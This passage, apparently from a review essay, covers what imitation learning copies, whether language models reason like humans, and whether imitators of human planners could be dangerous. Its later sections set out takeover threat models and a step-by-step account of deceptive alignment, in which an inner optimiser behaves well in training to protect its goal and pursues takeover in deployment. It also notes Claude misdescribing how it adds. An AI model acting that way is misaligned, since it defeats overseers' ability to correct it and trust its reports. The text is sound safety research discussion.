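so two positions and the acceleration are enough. When a network could see only two positions, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly, explaining 99.9% of its variation, but recovered the measurements of the ellipse less well, at about 90%. When it could see 100 positions, the figures reversed. The probe recovered the ellipse at about 99.8% and the force at about 90%.

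The networks that saw more past points also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the networks by prediction error would therefore have picked one that didn't use the demonstrator's method. These results rest on probes alone. A probe can show that a network contains a quantity, but not that the network uses it, and it can find only quantities that someone thought to look for. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network using Newton's method would cope better in truly new conditions.

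### Just enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of test to networks that had learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves. The transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. At that rate, about 6% of 60-move games would contain an illegal move if errors were independent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model is sound only if its move is legal after every legal sequence of moves.

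A network may be able to name the legal moves in a board game without tracking the whole board. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often had pieces of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves.

The reason is clearer in a simpler game, where a counter moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five squares and can't go off either end. Squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so the correct prediction is the same on each. The network needs to tell them apart only to work out when the counter will next reach an end, so the training loss rewards the distinction only indirectly, through predictions on later moves. Every network in the test made only legal moves, yet after further training they were worse at distinguishing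 squares 2, 3 and 4 from each other than from the ends.

The networks had still learned a good deal about the Othello board. After further training to predict which player had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same architecture without the earlier training on moves. Its representation of the demonstrator's state was partial, but good enough for most purposes and most accurate where the state affected the next move.

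### Chess without the search

Imitating a chess engine means copying a much longer process. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Stockfish, a leading engine, searches through such sequences and uses a small, fast network to judge the positions it reaches. Its developers trained this network to imitate the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on rules of thumb from human players.

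In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on position evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. The network plays strongly without running the engine's search. The planning is "amortized" because Stockfish does the searching in advance, while the researchers prepare the training data, and the network learns to give similar evaluations in one pass. Ruoss and colleagues point out that the network cannot do this by memorising, because chess has far too many positions.

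The network can't search hundreds of thousands of move sequences one after another in a single pass, so it doesn't reproduce that part of Stockfish's process. It might still look ahead to some extent within its layers. We can't tell from its playing strength, because a player could win the same games by recognising patterns, calculating, or both.

A network's playing strength is also weak evidence that it computes the same function as the process it imitates. Two equally strong players can choose different moves in many positions, and games mostly contain common positions. A mismatch is most likely where the correct evaluation depends on one long forced sequence that no familiar pattern reveals. As with the repeated squarings, there may be no shortcut to the answer.

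### Braking because the brake light is on

In the orbit and chess experiments, the imitator came close to the demonstrator's function. An imitator can fail much worse and still score well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes how this happens when a model mistakes an effect of the demonstrator's action for the cause of that action.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells an earlier example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. The human brakes because someone is crossing the road, but the model learns to brake when the light is on.

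Suppose the driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, which makes 20 errors, so it agrees with the driver 98% of the time. It would do equally well on a new recording of the same driver. But when a model that follows this rule drives, it never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is on and the light comes on only after it brakes.

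A model that watched the road could be right in every frame, but it would have to learn to recognise pedestrians, junctions and other cars. The dashboard light is easier to learn because it is a single bright spot. This is the trade-off in the free energy formula, where an easy rule with a slightly higher loss can be favoured until there are enough examples of its mistakes. Giving an imitator more information can therefore make it worse, since this shortcut would not exist if the camera couldn't see the dashboard.

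De Haan and colleagues proposed learning a rule for each possible set of causes, then testing the rules by acting in the environment. With 20 features there are about a million such sets, so their method trains one network that can use any of them. They saw signs of the problem in realistic imitation tasks but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial ones.

Later work found the same confusion in other settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that see several past frames, infer the demonstrator's last action and repeat it. This too scores well, since drivers mostly continue what they are doing. The paper's remedy needs no practice in the environment, but it requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading clue. *Causal Machine Learning* also reports that robots which learned a reward from human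 comparisons, instead of copying actions, showed this confusion in all three tasks that researchers tried, even with many comparisons.

*GABRIL* (2025) proposed another remedy, based on human gaze. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the expert brake and so turns on the light. On this view, the correlation in the recordings is real, and a learner needs information beyond the recordings to tell that it will vanish when someone else is driving.

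### Copying another network

When one network is distilled into another of the same design, realizability holds, because a student with the teacher's parameters would be a perfect copy. A failure to imitate the teacher therefore can't be explained by a difference in design, as the failures to imitate a human driver or a chess engine might be.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that student networks could make very different predictions from their teachers even when they had enough capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment, the teacher and student were identical image networks that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. As the researchers gave the student more artificial images labelled by the teacher, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate on real test images.

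These results are compatible because the teacher makes mistakes. An exact copy would be only as accurate as the teacher, so a student that does better must disagree with it somewhere. More data reduced the disagreement, so some of it comes from gaps in the data. Developers who want a good classifier may welcome the failure to copy, but someone who wants a copy because they trust the original loses that reason to trust the student on the inputs where the two differ.

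The gap persists in more recent experiments. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often a teacher and student of the same design gave the same top answer. Agreement was always below 100%. With small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a student's agreement with its teacher was only weakly linked to the student's performance, and that on two sets of arithmetic problems, students that agreed more did worse.

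These studies all compare outputs, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether an imitator keeps abilities that its outputs don't show. Developers sometimes try to make a language model forget dangerous knowledge by training it to behave as if it had none. Lee and colleagues found that a few steps of further training bring the knowledge back, even in an ideal case where the model had learned to imitate another model that had never seen the dangerous material. The imitator gave the other model's answers but kept its own old abilities.

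When a student that started from random parameters was trained to imitate a model with suppressed knowledge, it learned the desired behaviour but not the suppressed abilities. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method that damages a copy of the model with random noise and then trains the copy to imitate the original, which takes less compute than training a new student from scratch.

So two imitators that give similar answers can still differ in what a little more training would bring out, depending on what each had learned before it began imitating. Most practical imitators are like the first one, since developers usually take a model already trained on a great deal of text and train it further on a demonstrator's examples. The fresh student, by contrast, lacked abilities that its teacher had but never displayed, because the teacher's answers never required them. A student that shares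 its teacher's starting weights is an exception because it can learn more from the answers than they openly contain.

### Which cases count as copies

| Demonstrator | Did the function match? | Did the process match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program for modular addition | Yes, and one can check every input | No, the network used circles |
| Program that tracks shuffles | Up to about the training length | No, the network combined shuffles in groups |
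| Force simulation, 100 positions visible | Closely | Apparently not, the network fitted ellipses |
| Force simulation, 2 positions visible | Less closely over long periods | Apparently yes |
| Othello rules | Nearly always, in ordinary games | In part, with an incomplete board |
| Chess engine | Well enough to play strongly | Not the full search; the rest is unsettled |
| Driver with a brake light | In most recorded frames, but not when driving | No |
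| Network of the same design | Often not | Not compared |

Most often, the network closely matches the function but uses a different process to compute it. That process tends to suit the network's architecture. Layers that work on all the shuffles at once favour grouping, rectifiers favour absolute values, and access to a long history favours curve fitting. In the brake light case, the imitator instead learned a different function that happened to fit the recordings. So did the distilled image networks, though their errors were less dramatic.

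Networks learned the true rule under fairly special conditions. In modular addition, the rule is simple and the training examples cover a good part of a small set of questions, so few other simple functions fit. The network learned the right function but not the programmer's method of computing it. Only the network given two positions at a time seems to have recovered the demonstrator's own mechanism. It did so because Liu and colleagues had used their knowledge of Newton's law to remove the information that the alternative mechanism needed.

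## Do models trained on human text reason as humans do?

Researchers who train a network to track shuffled cups can check its steps against those of the program it imitates. Nobody has such a program for a human writer, so the comparison is much harder for language models. The dispute over whether language models think like people therefore began with arguments about what their training requires.

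### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting all the text on the internet is different from being a human, and harder. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write the line "8,633, 89, 97", a person picks two primes and multiplies them. A model that reads from left to right receives 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying is still easy, but no known method can factor the product in a practical time on an ordinary computer. If the smaller factor always comes first, the product fully determines the factors, so their entropy given the product is zero and the loss penalises any failure to factor.

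Other text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which perhaps no human could have predicted. A writer may spend days on an essay, while a model has to predict each token using a fixed number of layers. People also make mistakes without trying, but a model has to predict which mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

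Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who makes up nonsense words, free to say anything, and ends with "mongo". A model that gives "mongo" a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a loss of 11.5 on that word, and one that gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that reaches 20% after reading the speaker's entire social media history, though he makes clear that he isn't saying GPTs, OpenAI's language models, had reached that level. A mind could do this only if the history contained enough information. If the choice was partly random, no amount of intelligence can bring the average loss below the entropy of the speaker's choice.

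Yudkowsky concluded that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, and that it would be surprising if the resulting models thought the way humans do.

Most people who replied accepted the conclusion about ability, but one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that it applied to chess, arguing that a model trained only on human games would learn to play human chess, however large it was, and would lose badly to Stockfish. Another commenter answered that text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If every game record starts with the winner, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when a user tells it that White wins. Here, as with the primes, the predictor can't just repeat the writer's steps, because the text gives their results first.

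Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. He agreed that predicting text can require more than human intelligence, but he denied that this distinguishes it from being human. Brains, among other things, predict their sensory inputs, and doing that perfectly would also take unlimited intelligence. A friend of his had analysed particle collisions for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson, and to do that work a brain needs a model that predicts how huge numbers of collisions show up in the detectors. Any comparison of the two tasks therefore has to specify how well each is done. Predicting what you see well enough to live an ordinary life is easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but no model predicts text almost perfectly.

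Kulveit's main point was that brains and language models both have limited resources and must use them where they reduce prediction error most. This can favour copying the process behind a person's errors when those errors are predictable. For example, a pupil who always forgets to carry writes 36 + 59 = 85. A model can predict all of this pupil's sums with the fewest resources by adding without carrying, as the pupil does. If the pupil instead hits a wrong key at random, no process can predict the error, and a model would waste its limited resources by trying.

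Kulveit also warned against inferring much about a model from what would minimise its loss. Some people, for example, try to predict winning lottery numbers. Success would require godlike powers, but this tells us almost nothing about how they think.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and that it probably thinks in ways very unlike humans. But he thought we can learn little about actual models from how hard it is to predict perfectly. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without breaking it.

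Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it. He suggested comparing a model's direct predictions of how a news story ends with forecasts it makes by predicting the written thoughts of a person working out the ending step by step. If the written thoughts lead to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects. A model has picked up a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that no person has, but he thought copying human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically important tasks.

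This test is harder to interpret now because developers train current reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. These models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the steps may work because training rewarded them rather than because people reason that way. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked in 2024 that, for this reason, the question of what a pure text predictor could do was already losing practical importance. Reinforcement learning can also make the written steps less like human writing. In transcripts from OpenAI's research on scheming, a model that was considering whether to cheat on a task kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions".

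### Does a different task mean a different process?

Yudkowsky's conclusion about human-like thinking needs a further premise, that systems trained on different tasks end up with different processes. The pupil who forgets to carry is a counterexample, because predicting the pupil's answers is a different task from doing sums, but the same steps work for both. The same task can also lead to different processes. Two networks learned different ways to track cups because they saw the examples in a different order.

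The greater difficulty of predicting text adds little reason to expect models to reason differently from humans, because it can only shape a model's process on text the model learns to predict. A model that never learns to factor large numbers can only guess vaguely at their factors, and the existence of a perfect method doesn't affect its other computations. Transformers and brains have different constraints, which is a better reason to expect a difference. The small networks that imitated known programs mostly learned methods that suited their own architecture, and there is no obvious reason why larger ones would stop doing so.

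A writer known as janus offers a rival description, calling models trained by prediction "simulators". In this view, a language model resembles the laws of physics. The laws have no goals, but if you start from some situation and apply them repeatedly, you can work out how anything in it will behave, including a person with goals. A language model has similarly learned how text tends to continue. Given the opening of a dialogue, it can write the part of one character after another, none of whom is the model itself. Janus agrees with Yudkowsky that the model's ability isn't limited to that of the most capable writer in the data.

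Yudkowsky doubts that a language model is mostly an ability to behave like anyone, plus a simpler part that selects whom to be. He thinks working out exactly who is speaking is much harder than saying what that person would say. He compares the task to predicting how a flint will chip, which you don't do by becoming a process that behaves like flint. Christiano also thought that "work out whom to simulate, then simulate them" was probably a poor description of GPT, even if much of its ability comes from copying human steps. If they are right, accurately simulating a person may still depend on a lot of computation that the person doesn't do.

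The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), argues against the opposite mistake of inferring that a model trained to predict text can't really think. He distinguishes the process that trains a system from the processes that the training produces. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when the prediction is wrong. A child may learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still adds and carries in the ordinary way.

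Alexander gives the example of how Claude, Anthropic's language model, decides where to break a line of text. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a helix in six dimensions, and compares this with the line's maximum length by rotating one curve against another. Alexander adds that the cells that track location in the human brain also seem to use a strange geometry, shaped like a high-dimensional doughnut.

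This is a good answer to people who say that models "just predict the next word", but it gives no reason to think that models and people share a process. Two systems can both use strange geometry without using the same geometry for the same job. Alexander accepts that models' and people's algorithms will differ, perhaps in important ways, and attributes the differences to what each system had to predict and to its history.

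There is still reason to expect some shared structure, because human writing is full of human concepts and a model that represents them can predict it better. Evolution selected our ancestors for genetic fitness, but they could not take fitness as a goal because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, already has some representation of honesty or kindness before anyone trains it to be an assistant, though it may not use these concepts the way people do.

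### Adding one way and explaining another

Arithmetic allows a direct comparison between models and people because schools teach a particular method. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude adds two numbers through parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path might narrow the sum to between 88 and 97 while the other finds that it ends in 5, which leaves only 95. But if a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

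The training loss allows a model to describe one method of addition while using another. People who explain addition in writing usually describe carrying, so a model that does the same predicts their explanations well. A model that gets the sums right also predicts their answers well. The loss doesn't require the explanation to describe the model's own computation, so the model can learn to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

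A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence about its process, even when the account would be true of a person. But people's accounts are often wrong too. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite the addition result alongside studies of choice blindness, in which people's explanations of their choices don't match how they made them. According to these neuroscientists, human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking. The mismatch between Claude's account and its process could therefore count as a similarity between models and people, although Claude adds by a different method.

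### A workspace for words

The strongest evidence of shared structure comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from global workspace theory, an influential but disputed account of the brain. The theory holds that many specialised processors work in parallel, mostly without our awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays the same role in Claude, but took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

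At each token, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that every layer reads and adds to. The researchers calculated how a small change to this vector at layer ℓ would affect the vector at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ and h_final is the vector at the last. Multiplying h_ℓ by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The top scores belong to words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later, when its vector at that layer looks like this. Because of the averaging, the method finds concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, and not just the word it is about to output.

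Each token therefore corresponds to a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the combinations of a few such directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's vectors.

To test whether the model reasons with these concepts, researchers asked it for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it had a high score in the middle layers. When they replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the vector alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, the replacement changed the answer to match the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

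Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal before it works out the number of legs. If exchanging the animals had worked only because the spider direction already contains some trace of "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

The J-space also affects the model's answers far more than its share of the variation would suggest. The researchers built a separate representation of each unspoken concept by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply it. They then split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which held about 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions. Swapping only the remainder changed 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space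 part fixed.

Other tasks hardly used the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when the passage switched languages partway through.

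The character count from Alexander's example behaved in the same way. While the model was continuing a text with fixed line widths, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't move the line breaks. When someone asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. People can also do many things fluently without being able to say how, and bring some of the details to mind only when they need them.

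How human a model's steps look depends on the level of detail. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 ranked highest first, then 42, then 49. A person would go through the same numbers in the same order. If this model adds 4 and 17 through parallel paths, as in the 2025 study, it follows the schoolbook method from one operation to the next but not within each operation. The J-space may also miss some of the arithmetic. Attempts to swap one number word for another often failed, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the method doesn't capture how it represents them.

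The way models process language also partly resembles human thinking. When the researchers asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", English words for "big" appeared in its middle layers, and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long". A bilingual person might sometimes think through English like this, but someone who speaks only Chinese could not.

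Claude differs from the brain in larger ways. Dehaene and colleagues point out that the brain's workspace keeps its contents active through loops between regions, which transformers largely lack. The brain probably also has dedicated cells for its workspace, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Later tests found that Claude chooses between two readings of ambiguous evidence in a similarly abrupt way, but Dehaene and colleagues think it is still unclear whether Claude's limits resemble a person's. They also mention that Claude has no body or lasting memory of events.

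The method can find only concepts that match a single token. The work comes from Claude's developer, but Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and earlier helped reverse-engineer the modular addition network, replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters.

It is less clear that models developed this workspace by imitating people. Dehaene and colleagues stress that it exists before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so predicting text seems to be enough to produce it. But Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason why a workspace might be useful to any system that has to reason flexibly, since one part of the network can write a result once and many others can read it. On that explanation, brains and language models developed similar solutions to a similar problem. Studying a network trained on something other than human writing would help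 distinguish the two explanations. If it also developed a workspace, the resemblance between language models and brains would be weak evidence that imitation copies human processes.

### Imitating someone who is still learning

People also learn as they work. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a model trained to imitate the outputs of a system that keeps learning by adjusting its own parameters, as a brain adjusts its connections. The model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so to remain a good imitation, it would have to reproduce the effects of perhaps millions of further adjustments using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes considers this impossible.

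Some learners are easy to imitate in this way. Suppose someone rates a restaurant by starting at zero and, after each meal, moving the rating a tenth of the way toward that meal's score. The rating then equals 0.1 times the latest score, plus 0.09 times the one before, plus 0.081 times the one before that, and so on. A model that can see the list of scores could compute this sum in one step, without updating a rating after each meal. It would produce the same ratings as the learner by a different process, like the formula that replaced a loop of additions.

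Byrnes is concerned with learning in which each new idea depends on having understood earlier ones. He imagines training a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of everything before it outputs its next token. A student would spend weeks on the same books, and by the end her brain would have changed enough for her to understand the sentences. Byrnes says that sending her notes back in time to her earlier self wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to learn the concepts.

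One commenter objected that a language model can write notes and read them back, so it isn't limited to the steps in a single pass. It might work out a clear explanation of matrices, write it down and then build on it. The activations stored for those notes could have much the same effect as a change in the model's parameters. Byrnes answered that such notes are only a longer textbook, which the model has to understand again for every token. The commenter accepted that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought that larger ones might pass, especially after reinforcement learning had taught them to write useful notes.

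Nobody had run the experiment, and Byrnes's supporting evidence is indirect. He notes, for example, that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which fits his view that models gain real understanding only from training. But companies would also do this if models could learn from a prompt, only slowly or unreliably.

Another commenter found the argument convincing but thought it was really about transformers. If so, the problem is a failure of realizability, meaning that transformers can't represent the learner's function, and no set of examples could fix that. A different architecture might represent it, and imitation could then in principle pick out the right way of learning. Developers could also collect new data and keep training the model after release. Byrnes doesn't dispute that this might work, but says the learning would then come from the developers' training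 program, not from anything the model had learned by imitation.

The objection is therefore stronger for demonstrators who change a lot as they work. A person in HCH who spends a few minutes on one question changes little, so a model with fixed parameters might match their answers. But a mathematician who spends a year inventing a new field ends up giving answers that depend on concepts nobody had when the training examples were written.

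## Could an approximate copy of a human planner be dangerous?

People plan, so a model that predicts what people do has to account for their plans. For example, someone who wants a new kitchen may save money for months before doing anything visibly related to it. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that imitation is risky because a model could learn to plan from people without learning the limits on human planning, which could make it far more dangerous than any person. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that such a model would imitate people very poorly, and that training works against poor imitation.

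### Krueger's argument

Krueger gave the argument in three steps:

1. A flexible model with a reasonable bias towards simplicity, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. So it might plan towards the wrong ends. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals, meaning that it would seek things like money or control because they help with almost any aim.

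In his example, the person looks only a limited number of steps ahead, or cares how good an outcome is only up to a point, and the model learns a version of the person's planning without that limit. The argument applies to any demonstrator, human or not, whose decisions look like the result of long-term planning.

An approximate copy of a human planner can be dangerous if it lacks the human's limit on how far ahead she looks. Suppose an office worker can spend an hour building a tool that saves her some time each day. She looks ten working days ahead, so she builds it if it saves more than six minutes a day. A planner with no horizon builds any tool that saves any time, since even one second a day eventually adds up to more than an hour. If every tool in the training data saves either nothing or at least ten minutes a day, the two planners make the same choices throughout the data. But the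 unlimited planner would accept any finite loss today for any permanent gain. If control of the company's bank account would make its work slightly easier forever, it would go to almost any trouble to get it.

The copy will almost certainly be inexact, since most of the small networks that imitated known programs learned a different process. But the same experiments make it less certain that an imitator of planners learns to plan. The network that imitated Stockfish plays strong chess without running the engine's search. Krueger said in the comments on his post that a preference for simplicity favours something like planning over something like a lookup table. That is plausible, but an imitator could instead learn to recognise a familiar kind of situation and do what people usually do in it. This might be enough to run a meeting, but probably not to design a new kind of factory.

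Krueger had three doubts of his own. First, the human may know things that the model isn't given, and without that knowledge the model may find a very different solution. For instance, the worker might have a ten-day horizon only because her contract ends then. Second, the model's mistakes may be fairly harmless. Third, developers could restrict the model class to exclude anything that plans, although the resulting model might not match people on work that requires planning. Krueger said he was very uncertain how much the issue mattered.

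One commenter suggested using a discriminator as a defence. This is a second model that learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the human's. If the imitator seized the AI lab by force, which the human would never do, even a fairly weak discriminator should detect the difference. For subtler plans, the commenter wanted a discriminator that could also inspect the imitator's internal states, arguing that detecting a malicious plan is no harder than inventing one. Krueger thought it unrealistic to expect such a good discriminator in the coming decades, and said he was concerned with what might go wrong in practice.

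Krueger also argued against the common intuition that imitation is safe because it is myopic. Each training step only improves the model's answer to the present input, so nothing rewards the model for influencing the world. Krueger saw some truth in this, but he thought that a model imitating answers that come from long-term planning may behave as if it wanted influence, even though training never rewarded influence as such.

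### Takeover as a failure of imitation

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator probably wouldn't take control of humanity and then let it die out, because it would probably be good at imitating humans, and this behavior would be easy to tell apart from a human's. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who predicts otherwise should have to justify every step carefully, because training pushes the model towards a target that is itself safe.

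They then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including one from Krueger. In their version of Krueger's argument, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". The imitator may therefore explain some human actions as optimal and then act optimally in similar situations. For most goals, the optimal plan begins with taking over the world so that nothing interferes.

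Cohen and Hutter object that no human has ever acted optimally in this sense. A researcher may spend hours on the wording of a paper, and engineers may work for years on smaller chips, but neither acts anything like a planner that first secures control of the planet. Cohen and Hutter think the argument seems plausible only because it mixes two ideas of competence, the sensible, careful work that resembles what people do and the unlimited optimisation that is dangerous. No planner in the argument is both humanlike and dangerous.

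Even if people happen to do exactly what an optimal planner would in a few kinds of situation, the imitator still has to explain the rest of the data. Cohen and Hutter say it would be strangely cumbersome for a model to follow human planning in most contexts and switch to optimal planning in a few special ones. No one could collect a dataset of only optimal actions either, because people can't generally recognise them.

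In the office worker example, a few observations can be enough to correct a predictor that starts out favoring a planner with no time limit. Suppose that leaving out the ten-day horizon makes the planner's description 10 bits shorter, so a Bayesian predictor initially gives the unlimited planner 1,024 times as much weight as the correct one. The worker then turns down a tool that would save three minutes a day. If the correct planner gave this choice a probability of 99% and the unlimited one gave it 1%, the odds shift by a factor of 99 toward the correct planner. A second such choice brings the factor to 9,801, which outweighs the initial 1,024. Records of ordinary life contain many more such choices, including going home on time, leaving emails unanswered and settling for good enough.

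This is a strong answer to the version of the argument that Cohen and Hutter attack, but Krueger's version assumes less. His imitator only has to lack some limit, not be optimal at anything. A model could copy people's everyday laziness and still lack a restraint that people rarely need to show. However, the errors most compatible with the data are small, such as planning twelve days ahead instead of ten, which is consistent with Krueger's doubt that the mistakes would do much harm.

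In a forum exchange, another researcher presented Krueger with a Bayesian version of the reply. Krueger called it a very good argument but said he was still deciding how decisive it was. He had been imagining a neural network, not a Bayesian predictor. A network might learn through a series of sudden insights, so it could discover planning first and add the human shortcuts and restrictions only later. It would be dangerous in between, when it could plan but did not yet plan like a person. Evidence that networks often learn simple solutions before complex ones makes this order plausible. During training, however, a model's outputs are normally used only to compute the loss, so the period is dangerous mainly if developers stop training too early or let the half-trained model act.

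Cohen and Hutter also consider the idea that a messy learning system might settle on an explanation close to the right one. They reply that learning algorithms select explanations by how well they fit the data, so if a small edit would improve the fit, an advanced algorithm will probably make it. But the edit improves the fit only if the data include cases that the explanation gets wrong, and the examples for the summation program included no case where the missing exception applied.

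### An inner optimiser that waits

Krueger's planner goes wrong by accident, but *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes one that would imitate well on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues call inner optimisers "mesa-optimisers". Hubinger explained on AXRP that "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the inner optimiser sits below gradient descent, which is itself an optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the loss. If it behaves well in training only to protect that objective, they call it deceptively aligned.

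Cohen and Hutter spell out what this would involve in an imitator:

1. Part of the network is an inner optimiser with a goal that reaches beyond the present input.
2. It believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that gradient descent will alter its parameters if its answers differ from the human's, and that its outputs will affect the world once training is over.
3. It therefore gives the human's answers throughout training, so that its parameters, and with them its goal, stay as they are.
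4. In use, it pursues its own goal, by taking over the world if it can.

Such a model could have the same training loss as an honest imitator. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper claims only that deceptive alignment could happen, and that its examples come from reinforcement learning. They report that Hubinger believes the reasoning applies to any kind of training. They think an argument about one algorithm is poor support for a claim about another, but they still offer two objections to the argument.

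**The beliefs are unlikely to arise.** An inner optimiser in an imitator exists only because it helps the network predict people. To do this, it needs to model how its choices affect the computation it is part of. It doesn't need to believe in a world that continues after the next parameter update, or to identify itself with a particular machine. Cohen and Hutter conclude that Hubinger and colleagues assume a more complicated optimiser than they realise.

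Cohen and Hutter make a similar reply to an older argument, from Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that predicting well requires deciding what to think about next, so a predictor may contain a part that chooses these thoughts with the goal of predicting accurately. Since control of the world would help with almost any goal, that part might try to get it. Cohen and Hutter compare two models that this part might have of its own actions. In the simpler one, each action affects only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the other, actions also affect the outside world through the hardware. Engineers build computers to prevent such effects, so the simpler model has always been right, and the part has no reason to look for an exception.

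A language model's training data include a great deal about computers and even about how developers train language models. Cohen and Hutter accept that an inner optimiser could have all this knowledge. They think the added complexity comes from connecting its own possible choices to its model of the world, because knowing what happens on Earth isn't enough to predict what would happen if it chose differently. Nobody has measured how much complexity this connection adds. The amount could be quite small for a model whose training data include many conversations between people and earlier models, since these show what effects a model's outputs can have.

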